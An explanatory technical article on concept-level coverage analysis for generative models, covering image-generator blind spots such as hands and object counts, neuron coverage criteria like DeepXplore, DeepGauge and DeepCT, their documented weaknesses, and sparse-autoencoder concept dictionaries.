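# Finding what generative models fail to represent: concept-level coverage analysis

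## Blind spots and the idea of test coverage

Concept-level coverage analysis is a way to look for things that a generative model leaves out or distorts. A generative model is a neural network that learns from a large collection of pictures, text or other content and produces new content of the same sort. The analyst lists recognizable features that such content can contain, checks which appear in the tests or in the model's output, and investigates the missing ones. The idea of coverage comes from software engineering, where programmers measure how much of a program their tests run.

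### What image generators leave out

*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of simple things that image generators get wrong, such as human hands, objects in groups of four, and the blank white areas of documents.

The best-known blind spot of image models is hands, which they may draw with six fingers. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, gave Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX detailed prompts in four categories of roughly equal size (people, hands, objects and scenes) and asked viewers to mark the defects in 600 of the resulting pictures. Most viewers found no defects in 136 pictures of objects and scenes, compared with 18 of people and hands. The prompts were deliberately intricate, so a plain portrait would probably have fewer defects.

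The "groups of four" example needs a correction, because the study it comes from doesn't show that four is especially hard. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (Guo, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on requests for 1 to 15 objects. Each model made four pictures per prompt and passed if any of them had the right number. Even under this lenient rule, the models passed only about 60 to 80% of requests for one to five objects, 10 to 30% for six to ten, and mostly under 10% for more than ten. The difficulty grows with the number, and newer models still have the problem. *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found that five open models respond to small numbers, but produce the exact count in at most 21% of pictures when asked for between 12 and 30 objects.

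The white areas differ because hardly anyone would think to test for them. Bohacek and colleagues came across them by comparing real pictures with generated ones. Given captions that specified solid white on a document, none of the four models they examined (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky) produced it. These are older open models, and current ones may do better.

In this field, a *concept* is a recognizable feature of content that can be present or absent in an input or output, such as "palm tree", "four objects" or, for a language model, "polite refusal". A *blind spot* is a concept that a model fails to produce or handle as often or as well as its data or task would lead one to expect. That expectation can come from the prompt (for a count), from the real pictures (for white paper) or from anatomy (for hands). *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) treats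 any generated hand with six or more fingers as an error because outsiders cannot inspect all of a large model's training data.

### Why an average score hides them

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, ten of which ask for a hand. A model that fails all ten but gets 95% of the others right scores 94%. If it drew hands as well as it drew everything else, it would score 95%, a difference that is easy to overlook.

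An average can also combine different kinds of failure. *FineGRAIN* (2025) gives the example of a prompt for six oval stones, where a low score could mean that there were five stones or that they were not oval. When *FineGRAIN* scored counting separately, all five models it tested failed completely. Measures of overall realism are even less specific. A common one, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares summary statistics for a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones, and reports the difference as a single number that doesn't identify what is missing. Hands also fill little of the picture, and *HandEval* (2025) reports that the usual whole-image quality scores are poor measures of hand quality.

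Test results also depend on the choice of prompts. On GenEval, a widely used benchmark of how well images match their prompts, the top score was 0.61 in 2023, and recent models score about 0.90. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) uses 801 much harder prompts, including requests for large quantities and precise angles. The best image model tested, Nano Banana Pro, met all the requirements on 23.9% of the prompts that could be scored. According to *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026), GenEval asks for at most four objects, so a high GenEval score doesn't show whether a model can draw twelve.

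### How the models work

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. Many are diffusion models. A *text encoder*, itself a neural network, first converts the prompt into lists of numbers. The model then starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by the encoded prompt, until a picture remains. The models in Yue and Vance's experiments took 28 to 50 steps. Stable Diffusion and many others remove the noise from a compressed version of the image and expand it at the end. If no further randomness enters, the prompt and the starting noise determine the picture, so an experimenter can change one number word in the prompt and hold everything else constant.

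To produce text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the passage so far, selects one, adds it to the passage and repeats.

Inside, both kinds of model consist of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron takes the values from the layer before, multiplies them by weights that the network learned in training, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In the common version that Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, describe, this is

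$$u = b + \sum_h w_h v_h, \qquad v = \max(0, u)$$

where the $v_h$ are the incoming values, the $w_h$ the weights and $b$ the constant. The result $v$ is the neuron's *activation*. In their worked example the input is (0, 1) and the constants are zero. A neuron with weights 4 and 1 gets the sum 1, so its activation is 1. Its neighbour, with weights 0 and −2, gets −2, so its activation is 0. An internal activation is any such value between the input and the output, and a researcher with access to the network can read it off for every prompt.

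### Coverage in ordinary software

A *coverage criterion* is a rule that lists the items a test suite should exercise and reports the share it has exercised:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{listed items that at least one test exercises}}{\text{all listed items}}$$

Take a function that prices a bus ticket. The operator's rule is that passengers aged 12 or under pay 5 and everyone else pays 10.

```
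def fare(age):
    price = 10
    if age < 12:
        price = 5
    return price
```

Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that the tests run. The body of this function has four, and a single test with age 8 runs them all, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is the share of branches that the tests take. This function has two branches, one for when the condition after "if" is true and one for when it is false. Age 8 takes only the first, so branch coverage is 50%. Adding a second test with age 30 raises it to 100%. Both tests pass, since the function correctly returns 5 and 10. But it charges a twelve-year-old 10 instead of 5, because the programmer wrote "less than" where the rule needs "less than or equal to".

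A coverage figure shows that a line ran, but not whether the result was right. A test that called the function with age 12 and ignored the answer would add as much to coverage as one that checked it. Checking the answer requires a *judge*, the person, detector or model that decides whether an output is correct. Software testers call this an oracle.

Coverage also counts only what is on the list. Suppose the operator lets children under three travel free, but the programmer forgot that rule. The program has no line for it, so no unexecuted line will reveal the omission. This limit is the more awkward of the two for anyone looking for absences, and a similar problem arises whenever someone has to decide which concepts to count.

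Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, assembled 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs by drawing at random from the developers' own tests. They planted small artificial faults in the programs and measured the share each suite caught. Suites with higher coverage generally caught more faults, but they also contained more tests. Among suites of equal size, the correlation between coverage and the share of faults caught fell to low or moderate. For one program, Joda Time, it dropped from at least 0.80 to practically zero. They advised using coverage to find the under-tested parts of a program and not as a target.

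The result is less settled than its title suggests. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), with Holmes as a co-author, object that developers do not write tests by drawing a fixed number at random. They also argue that coverage and suite size rise together so closely that holding one constant is bound to weaken the other's correlation with anything else. Using 231 real faults instead of artificial ones, they built suites by picking tests one at a time and keeping each test that added coverage. These suites found more faults on average than random suites of the same size. Both papers are compatible with the view that coverage is useful for choosing which test to add next but is a poor measure of how good an existing suite is.

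### Four things "coverage" can mean for a generative model

In a program, the code supplies the list of items to cover. A neural network runs the same few arithmetic operations whatever the input, and its behaviour depends on the learned weights, so code coverage gives almost no information about how thoroughly it has been tested. Researchers have been proposing substitutes since 2017. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on the subject, with criteria for a network's internal states, inputs and outputs. For generative models, "coverage" has at least four meanings, which are easy to confuse.

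| Items on the list | What should cover them | What a gap means |
|---|---|---|
| The network's neurons | Test inputs | No test has activated this neuron |
| Concepts | Test inputs | No test involves this concept |
| Concepts found in real data | The model's output | The model rarely or never produces this concept |
| Concepts | The training data | The model had few or no examples to learn from |

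Neuron coverage is the closest analogue of statement coverage, and it is easy to satisfy, since Sun and colleagues remark that a few inputs from the training data can reach 100%. How well tests cover concepts depends on how the benchmark is designed. In NumBench, a careful example, the 80,000 core prompts, each about a single kind of object, use each of 1,600 categories 50 times and each number from 1 to 100 exactly 800 times. This balances categories and numbers separately but does not include all 160,000 pairings, so combinations need a separate coverage criterion.

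Bohacek and colleagues measured coverage by the model's output when they compared 10,000 real pictures with pictures that each model generated from the same captions. Coverage by the training data is usually the hardest to establish because few developers of large models publish their data.

A benchmark's prompts can cover a concept that the models it tests fail to represent. NumBench's prompts cover the number 97 as thoroughly as the number 3, but when Wadhwa and colleagues ran a balanced sample of them on five commercial image generators, none scored above 0.16 on requests for 76 to 100 objects, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. (They call results for more than 50 objects a stress test, because human counters also disagree about counts that large.) Reporting only that the benchmark had full coverage of numbers would therefore give the wrong impression of the images.

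### Three explanations for an absence

When a concept seems to be missing from a model's output, the cause may be the evaluation, the training data, or the model's design or training. More than one of these can apply.

The evaluation comes first because it is the easiest to check. The judge may have marked a correct picture wrong. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making pictures follow their prompts more closely, includes such a check. GenEval's automatic grader had failed 227 of the method's pictures, and a second judge, GPT-5.5, accepted 190 of them (83.7%). GPT-5.5 makes mistakes too, and the audit did not look at pictures that had passed, so it cannot give a corrected score, but it suggests that many of the apparent failures were grading errors. A judge's errors can even reverse a trend. Yue and Vance found that an object detector, Grounding DINO, counted fewer objects in one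 model's pictures when the prompt asked for twenty-five than when it asked for twelve, while people counted more.

Evaluation results also depend on how the prompts are worded. In the GenOlympiad experiments, a language model rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5 while the image model stayed the same. GPT-Image-2.5 met every requirement on 14.9% of the original prompts and 33.0% of the rewritten ones.

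Another possible cause is the training data. Bohacek and colleagues found that concepts which are rare in real pictures tend to show the largest mismatches in generated ones, but this correlation does not establish the cause. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) comes closer to a test because it controlled the amount of data, training models to draw a given number of objects from sets of 2,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 examples. All but the largest set led to early overfitting, in which models fit their training examples at the expense of new ones. With 10,000 and 50,000 examples, counting accuracy on new cases fell as training continued.

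Some absences are hard to explain by data alone. Three of the four models in the Bohacek study can draw a pan and the fourth, Kandinsky, cannot, although all four learned from LAION-5B, a public collection of over five billion captioned images. Yue and Vance's work on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium gives similar evidence. Large numbers can still be read from the encoded prompt in order of size, so the text encoder has not lost that information. The model can also draw large groups. When the experimenters started it from a noisy picture of a grid with the right number of objects, people found the requested count in 59% of the results, against 4% when only the prompt gave the number. The model fails at turning the number into a layout. Further training on pictures with known counts did not give large numbers a clear effect either, which suggests the cause is not simply a shortage of examples,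 though longer training on more data might change that.

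## Neuron coverage: how it is computed and why it misleads

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed it as the equivalent of code coverage for neural networks. It is attractive because the network's neurons serve as the list of things to test, so nobody has to write one. Most of the research is on image classifiers, and evidence on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, is much more recent.

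### Counting activated neurons

Let $N$ be the set of neurons, $T$ the set of test inputs, $\text{out}(n,x)$ the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $t$ the threshold. Then

$$\text{NC}(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

The formula in the DeepXplore paper uses the symbol for "all inputs" where this one uses "at least one", but the paper's definition in words makes clear that one input is enough.

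*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example network with five hidden neurons and one output neuron. For one input, four of the six neurons have a value above 0, so coverage at a threshold of 0 is 4/6, or 67%. Only one has a value above 0.75, so coverage at that threshold is 1/6, or 17%. Coverage accumulates over a test suite. If a second input activated only one neuron, and it was one of the two not yet covered, coverage at threshold 0 would rise to 5/6, although neither input activated five neurons.

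Activations in one layer may be much larger than in another, so testers usually rescale them before applying a threshold. They subtract the layer's lowest value and divide by the difference between its highest and lowest. For example, activations of 0, 2 and 8 become 0, 0.25 and 1. As a result, the strongest neuron in a layer always gets a 1, however weak its response, and a neuron's scaled value can fall just because another neuron in the layer became more active.

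Neuron coverage depends heavily on the choice of threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the coverage of unaltered test images on eight networks. The average was 85.6% at a threshold of 0, 22.8% at 0.2, 4.8% at 0.5 and 1.2% at 0.75. The definition of neuron coverage gives no basis for choosing among these thresholds.

### DeepXplore's evidence

DeepXplore is also a tool for generating tests. It takes several networks that do the same job and an image that all of them classify alike, say as a car. It then alters the image in small steps, each time in the direction that most increases

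$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \; - \; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \; + \; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to the original class $c$, and $j$ is a network that the tool picks at random. The first term keeps the other networks at "car", and the second pushes network $j$ away from it. The last term, $f_n(x)$, is the output of a neuron that no test has activated so far, and the two $\lambda$ values set how much weight each goal gets. When the networks disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong, so the tool can flag likely errors without anyone labeling the image. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on a photograph of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

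The tool found thousands of such disagreements in 15 networks. This doesn't show that coverage helped, because the first two terms directly favor disagreements. Pei and colleagues therefore made separate comparisons.

In tests, ten random inputs executed 100% of each network's program code but never activated more than 34% of its neurons at a threshold of 0.75. The failure of code coverage doesn't by itself make neuron coverage useful.

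They also measured coverage for the full MNIST test set, a standard set of 10,000 small images of handwritten digits. At the same threshold, the images together activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three small networks. A coverage percentage means very little without the threshold and the network, so these figures alone don't show that the test set leaves much of each network untested. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes an experiment in which just 25 random MNIST images gave almost 100% coverage of a digit classifier, while missing many of its errors.

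A comparison of image pairs on a network of 268 neurons was more promising. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared 45.9. Different content does activate different neurons, so a more varied test suite should have higher coverage.

In the last comparison, Pei and colleagues switched the coverage term off and on ($\lambda_2 = 0$ or $1$) and started from 2,000 MNIST images in each of three runs.

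| Run | Neuron coverage, off → on | Average change to the image, off → on | Disagreements found, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 237.9 → 283.3 | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 194.6 → 253.2 | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 170.8 → 182.7 | 734 → 658 |

With the coverage term on, the tool changed the images more but found about 10 to 14% fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues consider this worthwhile because many of the disagreements that a plain search finds have the same underlying cause. That is plausible, but they measure the change to an image by adding up pixel differences, which does not show how many distinct causes the tool found.

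### Ranges and combinations

A single threshold reduces each neuron to on or off. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, divided its output more finely. They run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output. The range between the two is where the neuron normally operates, and they cut it into $k$ equal sections. *k-multisection coverage* is the share of all these sections that the tests reach:

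$$\text{KMNC}(T,k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} \text{number of sections of } n \text{ that } T \text{ reaches}}{k \times |N|}$$

Suppose a neuron's output runs from 0 to 10 in training and $k$ is 5. Tests that produce outputs of 1, 1.5 and 9 reach the first and last sections, so they cover 2/5 of this neuron's range. An output of 12 is outside the range, so it reaches no section. DeepGauge has other criteria for outputs outside the range. *Neuron boundary coverage* counts those beyond either end, and *strong neuron activation coverage* counts only those above the top.

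Ma and colleagues tested these criteria with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. Adding these examples to a test suite raised its coverage. They concluded that higher coverage potentially indicates a better chance of finding defects. But correctly classified new inputs might have raised coverage just as much.

Many of the same researchers developed DeepCT, which counts combinations of neurons. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, again treat each neuron as on (1) or off (0), but they look at $t$ neurons of a layer at a time. (This $t$ is a number of neurons and has nothing to do with the threshold.) A pair of neurons has four possible states: both off, only the first on, only the second on, and both on. Their example has four neurons and four inputs:

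| Input | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | $n_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Input D alone gives 100% neuron coverage. For combinations, even all four inputs together are not enough. Four neurons form six pairs. The pair $n_1, n_2$ goes through all four states, but $n_1$ and $n_3$ are always on or off together, and so are $n_2$ and $n_4$. *Sparse coverage* is the share of pairs that go through every state, here 4/6, or about 67%. *Dense coverage* is the share of all states that occur:

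$$\text{dense coverage} = \frac{\text{states that occur, summed over all combinations}}{2^t \times \text{number of combinations}} = \frac{20}{4 \times 6} \approx 83\%$$

The experiment in favour of DeepCT is less convincing than it looks, because random alteration was bound to do badly on images where it had already failed to cause an error. The researchers made 10,000 random alterations of each of 1,000 MNIST images, set aside the 266 images for which this caused an error in one of their two networks, and drew 50 from the rest. On these 50 images, about 10% of the tests that DeepCT generated were adversarial, while none of the random ones were.

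The number of combinations is also a problem. In a layer of 64 neurons, the 2,016 pairs have 8,064 states, and groups of three have 333,312. A layer of 4,096 neurons has over 33 million states for pairs alone. DeepCT has to keep a table of these states and search for inputs that fill the gaps. Guo and colleagues point out in their survey that this can take a lot of computation for large models.

### What happens when testers aim for high coverage

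Harel-Canada and colleagues tested directly whether raising coverage produces better tests. They took two standard algorithms for making adversarial examples and added a term that rewards activity spread evenly over a layer's neurons, which raises neuron coverage. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they generated 2,095 test suites, each from 100 images. Because the suites were all the same size, differences in size could not create a misleading link between coverage and test quality, a problem that had complicated the research on ordinary code.

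For each suite, they measured neuron coverage at four thresholds and the share of images the network got wrong, which they treated as the defect detection rate. Eight networks, two attack algorithms and four thresholds gave 64 correlations between coverage and defect detection. They expected strong positive correlations of at least 0.7, but only 2 of the 64 were that strong, and 33 were negative. Most were weak, whether positive or negative.

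The two strong results, 0.76 and 0.75, came from the same network and attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. That network and attack gave −0.67 at a threshold of 0 and 0.04 at a threshold of 0.75. A tester could therefore conclude that coverage helps, hurts or makes no difference, depending on the threshold.

Higher coverage didn't make the tests better in other ways either. Harel-Canada and colleagues checked how realistic the images looked, using automatic measures such as the Fréchet Inception Distance. Only 1 of 64 results showed a strong positive link between coverage and realism, and 44 were negative. They also checked how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes, and found 3 strong positive links with coverage and 21 negative ones.

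Some of the harm may come from the method Harel-Canada and colleagues used. An algorithm that must also spread activity over the neurons is less free to optimize for errors, and the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% without the coverage term to 35% at its highest weight. The experiment is good evidence against making coverage a goal when generating tests, but weaker evidence against using it to compare tests collected in other ways. The paper states that it does "not claim that NC is useless".

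Li and colleagues also argued in 2019 that the errors earlier researchers credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search that produced the tests. This objection fits DeepXplore well because two of the three terms in its formula are for finding errors and only one is for increasing coverage. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) cites further work, including a 2022 study by Yang and colleagues, for the finding that higher coverage does not always mean a better model.

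Adversarial attacks designed to keep the change in coverage small still fool image classifiers almost every time. Raising coverage also does not reliably improve training. Researchers repeatedly expanded a network's training set with adversarial images that raised coverage. Coverage grew at every step, but the network's resistance to attack did not improve steadily.

### A measure without a threshold

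The early criteria may have been too crude. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed a more sophisticated one, neural coverage (NLC), which needs no threshold and accounts for how neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues explain how NLC works and argue that it isn't really a coverage criterion.

The calculation starts from the variance of each neuron's output over the test suite, which is the average squared distance from its mean. It then adds the covariance of every pair of neurons in a layer. For neurons $i$ and $j$ with outputs $o_i$ and $o_j$ this is

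$$\varsigma_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[(o_i - \mathbb{E}[o_i])(o_j - \mathbb{E}[o_j])\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the tests. The covariance is positive if the two neurons tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and equal to the variance if $i$ and $j$ are the same neuron. For each layer $l$, with $m_l$ neurons, NLC adds up the sizes of all these numbers without their signs and divides by how many there are. It then sums the layers:

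$$\text{NLC} = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i,j} |\varsigma_{ij}|$$

The variance of a neuron's output can fall when a tester adds tests. Kim and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose output is +10 on one test and −10 on another, for a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. The larger suite contains every test in the smaller one, so no sensible measure of coverage should go down.

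Yuan and colleagues had noticed this problem and suggested ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the value stays at 100 because the calculation ignores +5 and −5. If +5 and −5 come first, the value is 25, and it rises to 62.5 when +10 and −10 are added. Kim and colleagues measured this effect by putting the same test images in 20 random orders. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the gap between the highest and lowest value reached 10.42% for one network. On a simpler set of images, the largest gap was 4.22%.

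NLC also has no upper limit, so it can't be expressed as a percentage and testers can't use it to decide when to stop. It doesn't describe the whole network well either, because the last layer contributed over 89% of the total in the experiments.

These objections apply only to NLC. Threshold and section coverage can't fall when the test suite grows, don't depend on the order of the inputs, and can't exceed 100%. They have these properties because they divide a neuron's output into fixed pieces, which NLC was meant to avoid. Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure with the same properties may be possible, but they don't offer one.

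Their other objection applies to much of the research in this field. Yuan and colleagues had judged criteria by whether they ranked test suites in the "right" order. For example, 10,000 real images should have higher coverage than noisy copies of 100 images, because the real images are more diverse. Kim and colleagues reply that this depends on what "diverse" means. They made noisy copies of 100 images picked from different clusters of activation patterns. The network's activations on these copies stayed close to those on the full test set, whereas its activations on copies of images from a single cluster differed about 140 times as much.

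They also question whether tests that find more faults must have higher coverage. A suite of only rare and difficult cases may find many faults and leave most ordinary cases untested.

### Language models

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied seven of these criteria to transformer language models, including BERT, T5 and LLaMA, which range from about 110 million to 7 billion parameters. These models are small or old by current standards, but researchers can read their activations. A transformer computes a value for each neuron at every token. Ren and colleagues averaged these values over the text, which makes the calculation manageable but can hide a neuron that responds to a single word. A neuron with an activation of 10 on one token and 0 on nineteen others averages only 0.5.

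Their main experiment addresses the weakness in the DeepGauge argument. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions. Both contained small changes, but the model still classified the "noise" version correctly (e.g. "Htow" for "How") and misclassified the "error" version (e.g. "medicwne" for "medicine"). If coverage is sensitive to errors, adding the error texts to the originals should raise it much more than adding the noise texts.

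Error texts raised coverage only slightly more than noise did, so almost all of the increase came from the texts being new. Adding one set of error texts raised neuron boundary coverage on LLaMA from 0.450 to 0.675, but for models of LLaMA's type, the average increase was 0.221 with errors and 0.216 with noise. Over all the criteria and models, errors added only 0.32% more than noise according to the summary of findings, or 0.28% according to the detailed results. The difference was statistically significant for several criteria, so coverage does respond to errors, but far too weakly to help find them.

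The results on diversity were much better. Ren and colleagues compared a set of varied texts with sets made by altering a small sample many times. On classification tasks, coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations (each a single criterion at one setting on one model). For translation and summarization, their tables show 18 of 22. The exceptions were mostly NLC and threshold coverage at low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.25, every set of texts activated 100% of BERT's neurons, so coverage could not distinguish the sets.

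They also tested whether coverage reflects the balance of categories by comparing 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split equally between two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations.

In a final experiment they used coverage to guide the generation of new tests. A program changed texts at random, for instance by swapping in synonyms, and kept those that raised coverage as starting points for more changes. Each method produced 10,000 texts:

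| Guidance | Texts that the model got wrong |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three together | 2,045 |

The three criteria together gained 456 errors, or 4.56 percentage points, which matches the paper's abstract. The introduction gives 3.35%, which none of the results tables supports. Plain neuron coverage gained only 15 errors in 10,000 texts, which could easily be chance. The other two criteria did better, perhaps because they look for unusually high or low activations.

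The combined gain is real but modest, and achieving it takes extra computing time. Ren and colleagues recommend coverage as one tool among several. They suggest, for instance, using it to choose a varied sample of texts when there is only enough money to label a few.

This is the best remaining case for neuron coverage, and it goes back to what Pei and colleagues found with pairs of digits. Different inputs activate different neurons, so low coverage can be a sign that a test suite is repetitive. Kim and colleagues' objection still applies, because Ren and colleagues took their main diversity test from Yuan and colleagues and assumed the same "right" order. The experiment with categories depends less on that assumption, since two categories are plainly more varied than one, but anyone who knows the categories can count them without looking inside the network. Coverage is more useful for unlabeled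 data, though even there it only indicates that the tests are too alike and doesn't identify what is missing.

### Why an activated neuron is not a tested concept

To find a blind spot, a tester needs to know which concepts the tests or the model's output leave out. Neuron coverage would show this if each neuron stood for one concept. Pei and colleagues illustrate their idea with a network whose neurons stand for "nose", "red" and "wheel", but they add in a footnote that real neurons can't always be matched to particular objects or properties. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, an input containing any one of them can cover the neuron while the others remain untested. Conversely, a single concept may depend on a pattern of activity across many neurons.

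Even in the idealized network, neuron coverage misses the error that Pei and colleagues use to motivate it. They imagine a network that mistakes a face with a red nose, such as a clown's, for a car. Ordinary tests would miss this error because red noses are rare. But a photograph of a red car activates the "red" neuron and an ordinary face activates the "nose" neuron, so a test set can cover both without including a red nose. Only a criterion that measures combinations of neurons, such as DeepCT's, would show that the two had never been active together.

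Activation also doesn't mean that the model handled the concept correctly. In Yue and Vance's counting experiments, the encoded prompt preserved large numbers, but the pictures seldom showed the requested number of objects. A tester who looked only at activations could conclude that the tests had covered "twenty-five objects".

The most serious limitation of neuron coverage is that it can miss concepts the model never learned. An image generator that never learned to leave paper white may have no neuron for doing so, just as the bus-fare program had no line for the forgotten rule. Tests could then activate every neuron without revealing that white paper is missing.

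Even when neuron coverage finds a gap, the gap is hard to act on, because knowing that no test has activated a certain neuron doesn't help a tester decide what kind of prompt to write. A program such as DeepXplore can search for an input that activates the neuron, but Harel-Canada and colleagues' results suggest that such inputs tend to look less natural as coverage rises. It would be more useful to count things people can recognize, either concepts they write down themselves or features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another model's activations.

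## Choosing the list of concepts to cover

Calculating a coverage percentage requires a fixed list of concepts, called a *concept dictionary*. People can write one by hand, collect terms from picture captions, or train a sparse autoencoder to produce one. The choice matters because the analysis can only find gaps among the concepts in the dictionary.

### Lists from people and captions

A hand-written list starts from what the tester wants to know, as with NumBench's 1,600 kinds of object. Its entries have clear meanings, and it can include things a model never learned, such as leaving paper white. But it can include only concepts someone has thought of, and Bohacek and colleagues object that human-defined concepts miss patterns the user hasn't noticed.

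Hand-written lists also tend to be coarse. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer et al., 2025) mentions an analysis of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, in which the overall score was 54% but scores by topic ranged from 27% to 74%. Even a short list of topics can therefore reveal large differences in scores, but a label like "geometry" covers many skills, and finer labels take a lot of manual work.

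Captions take less work to use, because a program can extract the nouns and phrases from millions of them and count how often each occurs. But people write captions for their own purposes. Many captions in LAION-5B, for instance, are product descriptions. A seller may give the brand of a shoe and not mention the shadow under it, so a concept that is missing from the captions may still be common in the pictures.

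### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder learns a list of concepts from another network's activations, so it doesn't need one in advance. A single neuron in a network can respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of values across many neurons, called a *direction*, and letting these patterns overlap. The autoencoder is meant to recover these directions.

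Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a widely used version. The input $x$ is the list of activations at one layer of the network. An encoder turns it into a score for every dictionary entry, keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero. This gives a code $z$, which is usually much longer than $x$ but has only a few non-zero values. A decoder then multiplies each entry's direction by its value in the code and adds up the results:

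$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions, and $b$ is a learned constant. In practice the code also replaces any negative score with zero. Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to the original, by minimizing the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ non-zero values in } z$$

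An older version has no fixed $k$. It adds a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i z_i$, which discourages the autoencoder from using many entries at once.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, the dictionary has five entries, $k$ is 2 and $b$ is zero. To keep the example simple, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so each entry's score is the dot product of the input and that entry's direction. The input is $x = (2, 3, 0.5)$.

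| Entry | Direction | Score | Value in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −1.4 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 0) = (2, 3, 0), and the squared error is 0.5² = 0.25. If entry 1 stood for "palm tree" and entry 2 for "beach", this input would cover both concepts. The reconstruction omits the remaining 0.5 and whatever it represented.

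Even a dictionary with millions of entries can leave out much of what a model uses. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

Some entries also stop activating during training. In this dictionary, 7% were "dead", meaning they had not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, the share reached 90% in some experiments. Testers should remove dead entries before counting, because otherwise even an excellent test suite would reach only about 93% coverage here.

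### Different runs, different dictionaries

An autoencoder's dictionary can depend on the random seed that sets its initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the seed, then matched their dictionary entries, or *features*, by the cosine similarity of their weights. This similarity is 1 for vectors with identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

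By this standard, the two runs shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary had 131,000 entries. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features were understandable, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A tester who trained only one autoencoder could easily miss a meaningful concept that another run would have included.

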